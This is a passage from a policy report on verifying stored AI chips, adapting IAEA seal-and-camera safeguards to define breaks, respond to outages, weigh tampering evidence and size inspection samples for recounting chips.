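According to the IAEA's glossary, an anomaly in containment or surveillance does not necessarily show that anyone has removed material. Inspectors ultimately resolve it by verifying the material itself. Richter (2008) explains in *Containment and Surveillance* that the legal agreements behind nuclear inspection give seals and cameras the supporting role of registering anomalies while inspectors are away. Inspectors rely on accountancy to detect diversion. A broken seal is therefore a reason to inspect the crate, but only weak evidence that anything is missing.

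The IAEA classes an event as an anomaly if diversion might explain it, or if it keeps the agency from reaching a conclusion about the state. Evidence of tampering with equipment can qualify, and so can a failure to meet an inspection objective "regardless of the reason". A test for chips should also ignore the cause. A warehouse fire that melts a seal exposes the crate as much as a thief who cuts it, although the cause will matter when the monitoring body decides how to respond.

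The nuclear rule applies only partly to chips, because verifying a chip cannot show whether anyone has used it. A monitoring body that wrongly declares a break can correct its mistake by checking the other layers again. If it wrongly dismisses a break, it may go on certifying chips as unused without evidence.

The IAEA also requires notice by the fastest means available if someone has compromised a seal or camera, or may have to, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. This includes seals broken by accident or in an emergency. Under the standard safeguards agreement, the state must also send a special report if containment or surveillance changes unexpectedly.

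National authorities need the same information from the companies they regulate. An incident form from Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, DFAT (2011), has fields for the date and time of detection, the exact location, and whether the incident affects equipment that the IAEA installed. A form for chips should also record when the failed device was last known to be working. Since the example store's tolerable gap can be as short as three days, "fastest means" needs a specific deadline. A telephone call within an hour and a written notice within a day would be reasonable.

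### The break test

The test has four steps, derived here from the definitions of a gap and a break rather than from any treaty.

1. For each layer that protected the chips, fix the last time it was known good and the first time it was known bad. Also note when someone restored it.
2. Overlay these periods on one timeline and mark any time that no layer covered.
3. List the chips that someone could have reached during that time.
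4. Name which of the four claims (number, identity, integrity and non-use) no longer has support.

In the first step, only evidence that the monitoring body holds and can authenticate should count. A guard's statement that a camera was working on Tuesday does not make Tuesday the last known good time. If a camera's storage medium goes missing, as one did at Karaj, the last known good time is the end of the last recording that inspectors had already collected, which may be well before the incident.

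A working camera can also miss things. Richter describes older IAEA film cameras that held 7,200 frames. Over three months between inspections, that allowed one picture every 18 minutes, which is long enough for two people to take a server out of a crate and leave. A camera in a chip store should count as good only if it takes pictures often enough to catch the quickest act that matters.

### A worked example

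Suppose a room holds 250 crates, each with a passive seal. For simplicity, the room has one camera and no rack or door seals. The camera fails on day 10. An inspector arrives on day 12 and finds every seal intact, but does not have the part to repair the camera. A technician replaces the camera on day 31. On day 40 the inspector returns and finds one seal broken.

| Layer | Period it covers | Period in doubt |
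|---|---|---|
| Camera | Up to day 10, and from day 31 | Days 10 to 31 |
| Seal on the affected crate | Up to day 12 | Days 12 to 40 |
| Both together | Up to day 12, and from day 31 | Days 12 to 31 |

Neither the camera nor a seal covered one crate for the 19 days from day 12 to day 31, so this is a break. It affects only the eight chips in that crate, because the other 249 seals were still intact on day 40 and cover their crates for the whole time the camera was out.

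The inspector will want to review the footage from days 31 to 40. If it shows that nobody went near the crate, that is a bad result, because the seal must have failed while the camera was not recording.

An active seal on the crate could have changed the result. If its log showed a single opening, on day 35, the new camera would have filmed it, so no time would be uncovered and there would be no break. An unbroken record could still show a problem, such as someone stealing a server.

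Either of two simple precautions could also have prevented the break. On day 12, the inspector could have put a temporary seal on the door of the room. If it was still intact on day 31, that would have shown that nobody had entered by the door in between. Or the technician could have examined the crate seals on day 31. Finding them all intact would have shown that the broken one failed later, in view of the new camera. Anyone who restores one layer should therefore check the others before leaving.

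The fourth step of the test is to determine which claims the break has left unsupported. Without other evidence, that is all four claims about the eight chips. But suppose the loading bay cameras worked throughout and show that nothing entered or left the building, and the electricity meter stayed low. Then the chips are almost certainly still in the building, nobody brought in substitutes, and nobody ran the server for long. Only the integrity claim remains in doubt, because someone with the right tools could have altered the server in under an hour.

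Even without that evidence, eight chips running for 19 days at the speed assumed for the example store could perform only about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.5% of a 10^24 FLOP limit.

### Applying the test to common failures

For each kind of failure, the following table gives the start and end of the period in doubt and the evidence that would prevent a finding of a break.

| Event | Period in doubt starts | Period in doubt ends | A break unless |
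|---|---|---|---|
| Failed camera | Last authenticated image | First good image after the repair | A second camera covered the same crates, or their seals are intact |
| Broken or missing crate seal | Last examination that found it intact | Fitting of a new seal, after a check of the contents | Camera footage or the rack seal's log covers the whole period |
| Expired battery in a rack seal | Last authenticated log entry or health report | Fitting of a working seal | The seals on all 25 crates are intact, or cameras covered the rack |
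| Full storage medium | Last image saved | First image on the new medium | The device had already transmitted the missing images, or the crate seals are intact |
| Missed or late handover | Last handover that both parties signed | Inspection of the container and its seals | The container seal's log or the crate seals rule out an opening |
| Seal number that does not match | Last reliable record of the correct number | Fitting of a new seal, after a check of the contents | Photographs prove a clerical error, or another layer covers the period |
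| Data that fail authentication | Last data known to be genuine | First genuine data from a repaired or replaced device | The device's backup copy is genuine, or an independent layer covers the period |

Some storage devices overwrite their oldest images when full. The missing period is then at the beginning of the recording, so an inspector who looks only at the latest images will not notice it.

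A late handover often has an innocent explanation, such as a traffic jam, and a missing signature mainly leaves it unclear who was responsible. A separate IAEA guide for nuclear facility operators advises them to agree in advance exactly when responsibility passes. The receiving facility should check the containers, seals and number of items against the shipping documents, and keep the delivery isolated until it has resolved every discrepancy. If a lorry of accelerators arrives six hours late with every crate seal intact, the log needs correcting but the custody record is unbroken. If the lorry has not arrived, nobody can examine the seals, so the monitoring body should treat the shipment as a possible break as soon as it is overdue.

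An unexpected seal number may mean that a clerk swapped two digits, that someone replaced a damaged seal without logging it, or that someone opened the crate. The IAEA guide recommends practices that help distinguish these cases. Operators should mark each container with its own number, because removing a seal can make its number unreadable. They should also lock up unused seals, count them periodically and destroy used ones. The monitoring body could then at least establish whether the unexpected seal came from its own stock.

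Failed authentication can be trivial or very serious. If a file was corrupted during transmission, the device's own copy may still pass the check. But if someone has obtained the device's signing key, data that passed the check months ago could also be forged. The last known good time then moves back to the latest date when the monitoring body can show the key was still secure, perhaps when an inspector last examined the device. The monitoring body would have to rerun the test for the whole period since then, and might find a break that nobody noticed at the time.

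### The first hours

The monitoring body will often not know at first whether it is dealing with a gap or a break. It should assume a break until it has examined the other layers, because the precautions take little effort and some are useless if taken late.

Staff at the store should first stop all movement of crates into or out of the affected area, and hold any shipment due to leave that day. Under the IAEA guide, operators who find an item missing first search nearby and look for a recording error, and ask guards to control the exits only if that fails. That order suits nuclear sites, where radiation monitors may catch material at the exits. A chip store has no such detector, so guards should close the exits before anyone starts searching.

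Staff should next protect the evidence, which may later show why the layer failed. They should photograph a broken seal and leave it in place for the inspector. They should not restart a failed camera, since that might overwrite its memory. They should also save the access records and the handover log, and write down who was in the building.

Temporary seals on the doors or racks then stop the period in doubt from growing. If no inspector is nearby, the holding state's staff can apply them in view of a working camera. The IAEA guide advises operators to prepare stand-in measures for surveillance failures, such as a temporary guard post. A guard employed by the holding state would not reassure a monitoring body that suspects that state, so a portable camera with its own signing key would be better.

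Freezing a shipment is harder, because stopping a container might leave it for days in a hub port, the least secure point on the route. Unless there are signs of theft, it is usually better to add a seal, let the container continue to the next secure site, and isolate it there.

A freeze should not last indefinitely. The monitoring body should examine the surviving layers within the store's tolerable gap. If it cannot rule out access by then, it should declare a break and start checking the chips. It can withdraw the declaration if someone later recovers a usable recording.

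### How strict the test should be

The strictest definition would count every failed layer as a break. This would be easy to apply and hard to dispute, but inspectors would have to open many crates. Each electronic device in the example store covers between 25 and 1,250 crates, so even eight faults a year, spread evenly across the devices, would mean opening about 1,000 crates. The seals would then save very little work, and each opening would give someone another chance to damage or alter a server.

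Treating every failure as a break would become more burdensome as the system grew. The IAEA has reported using more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. If each camera failed once in ten years, the agency would have almost three camera failures a week. If it announced each one as a break, governments would soon stop paying attention.

A tolerant definition might excuse any outage shorter than a day unless there were signs of access. A state could then cut the power for 23 hours every week and gain about 50 unwatched days a year. Tolerance can also do harm when nobody is cheating. If a camera fails every month and nothing is ever missing, inspectors will get used to the failures and may stop checking the seals, and a real opening is most likely to go unnoticed then.

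Another option would be to declare a break when the probability of access exceeds some figure, such as 5 per cent, but there would be little basis for the figure. Richter notes that nobody can determine a detection probability for a facility where inspectors make only qualitative measurements or none at all. Checking whether a seal is intact is a qualitative measurement.

The overlay test is a better compromise. It excuses a fault if another layer covers the same period, but it does not excuse uncovered time because the cause seems innocent. Its main weakness is that it also counts trivial overlaps between faults, such as two minutes when both cameras in a room restart while a seal is awaiting replacement. The parties will probably want a minimum length. For a similar choice with radiation monitors, the IAEA guide advises operators to balance sensitivity against false alarms and to keep the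 alarm threshold secret from insiders. States that negotiate a threshold cannot keep it secret from each other, so the minimum should be no more than a few minutes, and short overlaps should be added together over the year to prevent anyone from exploiting them.

Gaps that another layer covered should also stay on file. The IAEA guide recommends more frequent monitoring and a search for the underlying cause when a facility has many irregularities. A chip agreement could require a new device and an extra visit when the same camera fails three times in a year, even if the seals covered every gap.

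The response can then depend on how many chips were exposed and for how long. One crate left accessible for an hour might justify a visit within the week. A 19-day period in which nobody can vouch for a room of 2,000 chips would justify sending a team the same day, since those chips could have performed more than 10^24 FLOP in that time.

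## Telling an accident from deliberate tampering

The break test deliberately leaves out the cause of a failure. The monitoring body will still want to know it, because a worn-out battery only needs replacing, while someone who deliberately disabled one camera may have interfered with others. Someone other than the holding state may be responsible. After the incident at Karaj, Iran suggested that it had foiled a sabotage plot, according to Bloomberg's *Nuclear Monitors Say Surveillance Gear Missing in Iran* (2021). Investigators had to consider an accident, an attack by outsiders and interference by Iran itself.

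### Which evidence deserves the most weight

Evidence is generally more valuable if the holding state has had little opportunity to change it. The table ranks the main kinds of evidence on that basis, most valuable first.

| Evidence | Who controls it | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical examination of the device | The monitoring body, once it has collected the device | Whether anyone opened it, and which part failed | Fire or rough handling can destroy signs of tampering or imitate them |
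| Authenticated logs | The monitoring body, if it alone controls the signing keys | What the device recorded, and in what order | A faulty clock or sensor produces genuine entries that are wrong |
| State-of-health data from before the failure | The monitoring body, if the device had already sent the data | Whether the device was deteriorating | Many innocent faults give no warning |
| Power and weather records | The grid operator and the weather service, which the state may own | Whether a blackout or storm came at the right time | The storm may have had nothing to do with the failure |
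| Interviews | The holding state, which employs most of the witnesses | What people did, and why | Witnesses forget, guess, or repeat what their employer told them |

Examiners should start with the outside of the device. The IAEA says its current cameras have housings that reveal tampering and batteries that can run them for long periods without outside power. If one of these cameras stopped during a short blackout, examiners should find out why the battery did not take over. The IAEA explains elsewhere that an active mechanism also protects the camera's cryptographic secrets, and examiners can check whether anything triggered it.

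Inspectors can only examine the parts they receive. At Karaj, the recording unit of one camera was missing. Its absence may support an adverse inference against Iran, but it cannot show what destroyed the camera. The holding state should be able to send an expert to watch the examination, since it has little reason to accept a finding it could not observe being made.

For logs, who controls the keys matters more than who owns the device. The IAEA (2020) reported that it shared the use of 195 cameras belonging to states or regional authorities and applied its own cryptographic keys to them, as it does to its own cameras. But a valid signature only proves that the data came from the camera, so a camera whose clock is wrong will still produce validly signed data with the wrong time.

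Health data are most useful when a device fails slowly. A battery that loses charge for six weeks and then dies has probably worn out. But a cheater could use the same history as an excuse, so the monitoring body should replace a weak battery before it fails.

Investigators can check claims about the power supply against the equipment's test results. *Lessons Learned in Testing of Safeguards Equipment*, by Pepper, Farnitano and colleagues, describes tests in which an IAEA camera system kept working through power interruptions of up to one second and was fully operational after surges of 2,000 volts. If the holding state blamed such a system's failure on a half-second interruption, investigators should look for another cause. They can also compare the state's weather records with those of neighbouring countries.

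Interviews come last, but they can save a lot of time. If a cleaner admits to unplugging a camera, inspectors may learn in five minutes what a laboratory would need a month to work out. Inspectors should interview witnesses separately, and before showing them the logs, so that they can compare each account with evidence the witness has not seen.

### A fault that could have passed for tampering

The best-documented investigation of this kind concerned the IAEA's first digital cameras. One failed during field trials in 1997, and its data was altered and corrupted. Engineers suspected poor electrical grounding. The agency approved the cameras in July 1998, and more failed over the following year. Images had the wrong dates and times, and cameras lost their internal settings.

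The designer now suspected a timing circuit and released new software in December 1999 to correct the problem. Between March and June 2000, cameras with the new software failed in the same way. The IAEA tried magnetic pulses, electrical tests and communication tests, but none produced the same symptoms. In August, the Fraunhofer Institute in Germany exposed a camera to neutrons, and every symptom appeared. Neutron radiation in nuclear facilities had been disrupting the cameras' electronics. The original specifications did not mention radiation, so the designer had not allowed for it.

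Several cameras had wrong dates and lost settings, which an investigator might expect from someone trying to hide an event, but the cause was innocent. Reproducing the whole set of symptoms finally established the cause, after two plausible explanations had failed. A monitoring body for chips should therefore keep spare devices of every version it uses, so that it can test a suspected cause on an identical device. Pepper and colleagues point out that repairs and upgrades leave an organisation with many versions of the same equipment, and that it needs to know which version is where.

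Investigators took more than three years from the first failure to find the cause. The American support programme for the IAEA spent over $500,000 on finding and correcting the fault, in addition to the cost of independent tests.

### What failure rates can show

Failure statistics can be used to estimate how many outages to expect, but not to identify the cause of a single outage. If a store has 20 cameras and each fails on average once in five years, the monitoring body should expect four outages a year. If the failures are independent and the rate is constant, eight or more will occur by chance in about one year in 20, and ten or more in less than one year in 100. Eight outages in a year would be a reason to look for a common fault, and ten would be a much stronger reason.

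A constant failure rate is a simplification. Hooper and Kerr (1984), in *An Analysis of IAEA Surveillance Camera Reliability*, made the same assumption for the agency's cameras but concluded that the number of frames before failure was a more useful measure than time. A camera that takes a picture every minute reaches a given frame count ten times as fast as one that takes a picture every ten minutes. Cameras at a busy loading bay might therefore fail more often than cameras in a quiet aisle without any tampering, though the effect may be weaker in digital cameras, which have fewer moving parts.

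The rate of once in five years is an assumption, and published data do not establish the real rate. According to *Transition to CCTV surveillance for safeguards*, the IAEA's main film camera system was 95.7 per cent reliable in 1986, counting human failures. By 2019 the agency's cameras and electronic seals had exceeded a target of 99 per cent. That target and the 99.9 per cent reported in 2025 are shares of uses, and the IAEA does not define a use as a period of time. Reliability of 99.9 per cent would mean one failure in about 2.7 years of operation if a use lasted one day, or one in 250 years if it lasted three months.

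The field trials of the digital cameras measured failures per period of operation, which is the right unit, and recorded one failure in 170 months, or about 14 camera-years. A single failure is very weak evidence, because it is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from one failure in two and a half years to one in several centuries. The trials also did not show how the cameras would perform near neutron sources. A monitoring body should therefore count its own failures per year of operation, separately for each model and type of location. It should also record which part failed. The recording units were the weakest part of the IAEA's early television systems, so a failed recorder would have been less surprising than the failure of a normally robust part.

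Failure statistics are more useful when two devices fail together. Suppose two cameras watch the same door, and each fails on average once in five years. Each then has about a 1 in 1,825 chance of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail on a given day is the square of this, or about 1 in 3.3 million, and the chance that this happens at some point in a year is about 1 in 9,000. If both do fail on the same day, a shared cause is much more likely than coincidence.

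This figure applies to two cameras named in advance. Twenty cameras form 190 possible pairs, so the chance that some pair will fail on the same day in a given year is about 1 in 48. An investigator who notices afterwards that a camera in room 1 and a camera in room 4 failed together should use the 1 in 48 figure, which makes the coincidence much less striking.

A shared cause can also be innocent. Both cameras may have lost power, come from the same faulty batch, or been serviced by the same careless technician. If a blackout long enough to drain the batteries happens once in ten years, it is about 900 times as likely as two independent failures on the same day. The cameras in the example store already have separate power supplies, and different batteries and service dates would further reduce the innocent causes they share. A joint failure would then be stronger evidence of tampering.

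### How much a suspicious sign should count

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine the frequency of tampering with the strength of the evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds:

*odds after the sign = odds before the sign × (chance of the sign if deliberate ÷ chance of the sign if accidental)*

Suppose one outage in 1,000 is deliberate, so the odds of tampering are 1 to 999. After an outage, inspectors find that someone opened the door to the room shortly beforehand without logging it. If this happens before 50 per cent of deliberate outages and 1 per cent of accidental ones, it is 50 times as likely when the outage is deliberate. The odds of tampering therefore rise to 50 to 999, a probability of about 5 per cent.

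The result seems low because accidents are much more common than tampering. Among 100,000 outages, 100 would be deliberate, and 50 of those would involve an unexplained door opening. But 999 of the 99,900 accidents would involve one too, so only 50 of the 1,049 outages with an unexplained door opening would be deliberate.

A second sign of the same strength, such as grid records showing no blackout if the holding state blamed one, multiplies the odds by 50 again. That brings them to 2,500 to 999, or a probability of tampering of about 71 per cent. This would justify a thorough investigation, but an inspectorate that accused the state every time it reached this figure would be wrong in almost three cases out of ten.

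Much depends on the starting estimate, called the prior:

| Share of outages assumed deliberate | After one sign | After two independent signs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 per cent | 20 per cent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 per cent | 71 per cent |
| 1 in 100 | 34 per cent | 96 per cent |

Nobody has the data to choose confidently between these rows. In a store with four outages a year, a prior of 1 in 1,000 implies one deliberate outage every 250 years. That prior may be reasonable for a state that has cooperated for a decade, but it is far too low for one that has just threatened to leave the agreement. Rival governments are unlikely to agree on a prior. The monitoring body could avoid having to settle on one by reporting how strongly each sign favours tampering and letting governments apply their own priors.

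The 71 per cent also depends on the signs being independent. One fault produced both the wrong dates and the lost settings in the IAEA's cameras, although they looked like two signs. Suppose that a second sign always accompanies the first when an outage is deliberate, and accompanies it half the time when the outage is accidental. The second sign then only doubles the odds, raising the probability from 5 per cent to 9 per cent. Investigators should ask whether a single fault could explain everything they have found before they multiply the odds for each sign.

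Perfect agreement can be suspicious. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows that more unanimous evidence can reduce confidence in a conclusion if the source of the evidence may have suffered a systemic failure. Suppose guards at a storage site are asked when the lights went out, and each honest guard independently has an 80 per cent chance of giving the official time. Ten honest guards would all give it about 11 per cent of the time, but 20 would do so only about 1 per cent of the time. If there was initially a 1 per cent chance that someone had coached them all to give that time, unanimity among ten guards raises that chance to about 9 per cent, and among 20 to about 47 per cent.

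### Why a cheater would imitate ordinary failures

An inspection game is a mathematical model of a contest between an inspector with limited resources and an operator who may break the rules. In *Inspection Games over Time*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) distinguish two errors an inspector can make: raising a false alarm and missing a violation. Medical researchers often fix the acceptable rate of false alarms by convention. Avenhaus and Krieger argue that international inspectors cannot do this, because a false alarm can have serious consequences for both sides, which inspectors have to weigh explicitly.

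A monitoring body that wants few false alarms has to tolerate a normal number of outages, and a cheater would exploit that tolerance. In an example calculated for this report, cameras have an average of four accidental outages a year, and the monitoring body starts a special investigation at ten. If the cameras were ten times as reliable, it would expect 0.4 outages a year and could start an investigation at three. In both cases, a false alarm would occur in about 0.8 per cent of years.

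| Deliberate outages in the year | Chance of an investigation with ordinary cameras | Chance of an investigation with cameras ten times as reliable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 per cent | 0.8 per cent |
| One | 2 per cent | 6 per cent |
| Two | 5 per cent | 33 per cent |
| Three | 11 per cent | 100 per cent |

If a site uses ordinary cameras, a cheater could cause three camera outages a year and usually escape notice. Better cameras would make it harder to hide tampering this way, without causing more false alarms.

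One of Avenhaus and Krieger's simpler games gives an estimate of the effect on deterrence. The inspector makes one surprise visit, on one of three possible dates, and a final inspection at the end of the period always finds any violation. The operator gains a fixed amount for each interval that a violation goes undetected, and incurs a penalty once caught. If the surprise visit never misses a violation, cheating is not worthwhile when the penalty exceeds the gain from about 1.8 intervals. That threshold rises to 2.7 intervals if the visit misses violations half the time, and to four if it always misses them.

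Suppose the inspector only counts outages during the surprise visit, and the cheater needs three. With ordinary cameras, the inspector would miss the violation 89 per cent of the time, so the penalty would have to exceed the gain from about 3.7 intervals. With the more reliable cameras, it would only have to exceed the gain from 1.8 intervals. Better cameras would therefore deter a state that the existing penalties do not deter now. This matters because stronger penalties require agreement among governments, while the monitoring body can buy better cameras itself.

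Reliability also makes each suspicious sign more informative. If accidents become ten times rarer and tampering stays as common, the share of outages that are deliberate rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100. The unexplained door opening would then raise the probability of tampering to 34 per cent instead of 5.

Counting outages works much less well against a cheater who needs only one, since even with the better cameras that outage would trigger an investigation only 6 per cent of the time. The monitoring body therefore has to examine every outage, which it can do more thoroughly when there are fewer. Putting two cameras on each door also helps, because they almost never fail together by chance, so a cheater who has to disable both cannot pass the outage off as an ordinary failure.

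Reliability takes work, however. The IAEA attributes its results to redundant, modular systems and preventive maintenance. In 2019 its staff spent 1,133 days in the field installing, maintaining and supporting equipment, not counting travel.

### Whether to wait for the cause

Inspectors have reason to act before they know the cause, because the chips need checking either way and an investigation can take far longer than the chips can safely go unchecked. The IAEA needed years to explain its camera faults, while the tolerable gap for the example store can be three days. If inspectors had to prove tampering first, a state that had tampered could gain time by disputing every finding. Likewise, the IAEA's (2026) warning to Iran about possible diversion did not depend on who had caused the interruption.

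Iran objects that this ignores who was responsible. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, quotes Kazem Gharibabadi, Iran's deputy foreign minister, as saying that the agency cannot overlook those who carried out the attacks and then demand that Iran bear the technical and political costs. A state that hosts a chip storage site could reasonably make the same objection after a foreign air strike or cyberattack.

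The cause also matters for practical reasons. If a fault in one model of camera caused the outage, replacing it with the same model could lead to another outage, as the IAEA's software upgrade did. If someone has obtained a signing key, inspectors may need to check other stores that nobody had suspected.

On balance, the monitoring body should start checking the chips immediately and investigate the cause at the same time. Gharibabadi's argument is somewhat persuasive about who should pay and who deserves blame, but inspectors still need to find out what is in the store. They should begin with the precautions they would take for tampering, including tests for altered hardware, and narrow the work if they find good evidence of an accident. For example, if they find that a battery leaked and the authenticated logs show no entry to the room, they may be able to leave the crates closed.

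The IAEA also treats these as separate tasks. According to FDD, IAEA staff assess how a failure affects the agency's conclusions where appropriate, and they also analyse why failures happen, partly to develop more rugged equipment. Some failures will remain unexplained even after careful investigation. The monitoring body should record them as unexplained rather than call them accidents by default, because a later failure of the same kind may supply the missing evidence.

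## Recounting the chips after a break

While investigators look for the cause of a break, inspectors must find out whether any chips are missing. In most breaks they need to check only the crates that someone could have reached. The worst case is a break that covers a whole store. Suppose a long power cut stops every camera and electronic seal in the example store, and testers then discover a flaw in the type of passive seal used on its crates. No layer can rule out access, so all 1,250 crates are in doubt.

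### The order of work

The monitoring body should first extend the freeze on transfers to every other declared site in the country that holds the same model of chip. It should also post people at the exits during the count. Baker suggests this for inspections of data centres, where staff might otherwise move hidden chips to avoid the inspectors. At a store, it also stops anyone from moving counted crates to another room to be counted again.

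Inspectors then count every crate and compare the crate numbers with the baseline. With 25 crates in each of 50 racks, this should take a few hours, and it will reveal any missing crates. Any extra crate also needs an explanation, because it may have come from an undeclared stock.

Next, they weigh each crate and examine its seal and walls. Even a seal with a known flaw is worth examining, since a careless thief may have left signs of tampering. Finally, they open a random sample of crates and count the chips inside.

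The monitoring body has to choose the sample itself, because a thief who knows which crates inspectors will open can leave those full. It should make the draw after the transfers stop, and release each crate number only when a team is ready to open that crate. Taking every fifth crate is too easy to predict, although it would be simpler and the IAEA's glossary includes sampling at fixed intervals among its procedures. If the holding state suspects inspectors of picking crates for other reasons, each side can write down a secret number. They reveal the numbers together, and a computer uses the sum to make the draw.

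It should also choose the inspectors. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) describes how the defendants in the dummy-server case allegedly got through the manufacturer's audits. One is accused of arranging for a "friendly" auditor and working with the buyer's executives to manage access. The defendants also allegedly helped produce false leases to make it seem that the buyer had enough data-centre space for its purchases. According to EconoTimes, prosecutors say Ting-Wei Sun answered questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

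### How many crates to open

Attribute sampling is the standard method when each check has a yes-or-no result, such as whether a crate still holds all eight chips. The sample size depends on three numbers. *N* is the population, or the number of items that inspectors could select. *M* is the number of missing items that the sample must be able to detect. *β* is the chance that inspectors will accept of detecting none of them.

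If inspectors select *n* items at random, any particular missing item has a chance of *n/N* of being in the sample and 1 − *n/N* of escaping it. The chance that all *M* escape is roughly that figure multiplied by itself *M* times:

*(1 − n/N)^M = β*

Solving for *n* gives the sampling rule:

*n = N × (1 − β^(1/M))*

The IAEA uses the same formula and rounds the result up. The formula is an approximation, because when one missing item is left out of the sample, the others are slightly more likely to be in it. The error is harmless because it only makes the sample slightly larger than necessary. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* finds that the excess is at most three items in all cases relevant to nuclear inspection.

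Suppose inspectors want a 95 per cent chance of detecting the loss of 104 chips from the example store, so *β* is 0.05. Those chips are about 1 per cent of the store, or the contents of 13 crates. At the speed assumed earlier, they would need about nine months to perform 10^24 FLOP. The sample size needed depends heavily on what inspectors select and how the thief spread the loss.

| What the thief took | What inspectors select | N | M | Sample needed |
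|---|---|---|---|---|
| 104 chips in any pattern | Single chips | 10,000 | 104 | 284 |
| All the chips from 13 crates | Crates | 1,250 | 13 | 258 |
| Four chips from each of 26 crates | Crates | 1,250 | 26 | 137 |
| One chip from each of 104 crates | Crates | 1,250 | 104 | 36 |

The formula gives 257.3 for the 13 emptied crates, and an exact calculation gives 257. Spreading the theft makes it easier to detect because it affects more crates.

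Selecting single chips works equally well for every pattern and requires looking at only 284 chips. But inspectors would have to open about 257 crates to reach them, as many as if they had planned for 13 emptied crates. Once a crate is open, they may as well count all eight chips.

Inspectors do not know the pattern of theft, so they should plan for the one that is hardest to find, in which the thief empties as few crates as possible. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* makes the same assumption about nuclear material, and examines what happens when some items hold more than others. In the example store, every crate holds eight chips, so this complication does not arise. If some crates held 16, a thief could take 104 chips from only seven of them, and a simple random sample from the 1,250 crates would have to grow to 436. Inspectors could do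 better by sampling the larger crates more heavily.

The recount should sample only the crates that the break exposed. If the break affected one room of 250 crates and 13 of them had been emptied, a sample of 52 would give the same 95 per cent chance of finding at least one emptied crate.

How much certainty to ask for is a policy choice. The IAEA commonly plans for detection probabilities of 20, 50 or 90 per cent, which it calls low, medium and high. The next table shows how many crates in the example store are required for each of these levels and for 95 per cent.

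| Chance of detection | 3 crates emptied | 13 crates emptied | One chip taken from each of 104 crates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 90 | 22 | 3 |
| 50 per cent | 258 | 65 | 9 |
| 90 per cent | 670 | 203 | 28 |
| 95 per cent | 790 | 258 | 36 |

A sample of 258 crates would therefore have only a 50% chance of finding three emptied ones, even though the 24 chips removed from them would exceed the 16-chip limit that Scher and colleagues propose. This is why inspectors opened every crate for the baseline, and they will have to do so again for a new baseline of the same quality.

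Inspectors can avoid choosing between a quick sample and a full count by opening all the crates in random order. The crates opened so far are then always a random sample, and the inspectors' confidence grows as they work. If a team of two needs half an hour for each crate, five teams working ten hours a day would open 100 crates a day. They would pass 258 crates on the third day and 790 on the eighth, and reach the last crate on the thirteenth. If they have found nothing wrong after three days, governments can relax somewhat while the work continues.

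If inspectors find an emptied crate, they need to work out how much was stolen, not just whether a theft occurred. The IAEA draws up a follow-up sampling plan in such cases, but a sample gives a poor estimate of a small loss. If a sample of 258 crates included three empty ones, the whole store could plausibly have anywhere from three to about 40. Inspectors who find an emptied crate should therefore open all the others.

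### What weighing adds

Weighing every crate covers the whole store instead of a sample, without opening any of them. But it requires a baseline weight for each crate, because timber crates of the same design can differ by more than the weight of a chip.

Any scale will show that a crate has lost its server, but a single missing chip is harder to detect. Suppose an accelerator and its heat sink together weigh 2 kilograms, and the measured weight of an untouched crate varies with a standard deviation of half a kilogram, partly because timber absorbs moisture. If inspectors open every crate that is at least 1.5 kilograms lighter than its baseline weight, they will open one or two untouched crates and about 84 per cent of the crates that are missing one chip. If a thief took one chip from each of 104 crates, inspectors would open about 87 of them.

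A thief can defeat weighing with ballast, such as a steel plate in place of a chip or sandbags in place of a server. Inspectors therefore still need a random sample of at least 258 crates, because 13 crates of sandbags would pass the weighing. But a thief who removed chips without replacing their weight will probably be caught before anyone opens a crate, so the sample is mainly needed to find ballast and dummies. Inspectors should open any light crates in addition to the random sample.

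If a team needs five minutes to take a crate out of its rack, weigh it and put it back, five teams will need about two days for the weighing. Opening 258 crates brings the total to nearly five days, longer than the three-day tolerable gap for a store of this size. Ten teams could finish in about two and a half days. This is a modest effort by nuclear standards. Baker cites an IAEA publication that says checking the inventory of a large nuclear facility can occupy up to ten inspectors for 7 to 14 days.

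### Missing, dummy and altered chips

Counting works only if inspectors can tell when something is wrong with an item. The IAEA distinguishes three levels of defect by how much of an item's declared material is missing. In a gross defect, all or most of the material is missing. In a partial defect, some fraction remains, and in a bias defect, only a small fraction is missing. Detecting each level requires a more precise measurement than the one before.

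For chips, sorting defects by the test that exposes them makes more sense than sorting them by how much is missing. The IAEA would call a crate full of dummies a gross defect because none of the declared material is there, but in the adaptation below it is a partial defect because a simple count would not find it.

| Defect | Nuclear material | AI chips | Test that finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross | All or most of the material is missing | A chip or a whole server is missing | Opening the crate and counting, or weighing if there is no ballast |
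| Partial | Some of the material is missing | A dummy or a less capable chip is in the slot | Starting the server and running a timed calculation |
| Bias | A small fraction is missing | The chip works normally, but someone has subtly altered it | Comparing its firmware and physical measurements with the baseline |

A dummy chip will not start. A less capable chip may start, and someone could have changed its firmware to report the wrong model, but it cannot calculate faster than its circuits allow. Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, has about a third of the H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. A timed calculation that also fills the memory would expose the substitution within minutes.

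The store's electricity supply limits how many chips inspectors can test at once. If it can run about 100 chips, inspectors can test 12 servers at a time, so 258 servers would take 22 batches, or 11 hours at half an hour per batch. The tests also show up in any power log on the chips, so inspectors should read the log before they start and record the length of each test, so that nobody later mistakes the tests for secret use.

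The manufacturer's auditors in the dummy-server case apparently ran no test that could distinguish a replica from a server, so a larger sample would not have helped them. According to the US Department of Justice, the defendants later reused some of the replicas for a government inspection.

Inspectors need a larger sample if their test sometimes misses a dummy server. If they recognise a dummy in only 80 per cent of cases, and their mistakes are independent, they need to open 322 crates instead of 258. If a well-made dummy always passes the test, no sample is large enough.

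Altered chips are the hardest to find by checking chips one at a time, because ordinary chips of the same model differ slightly from each other. *The effectiveness of sampling plans* examines a way around the equivalent problem in nuclear material. Inspectors test each item against a threshold and also combine the differences between the declared and measured values for all the items they checked. The combined figure is better than the individual tests at detecting many small falsifications.

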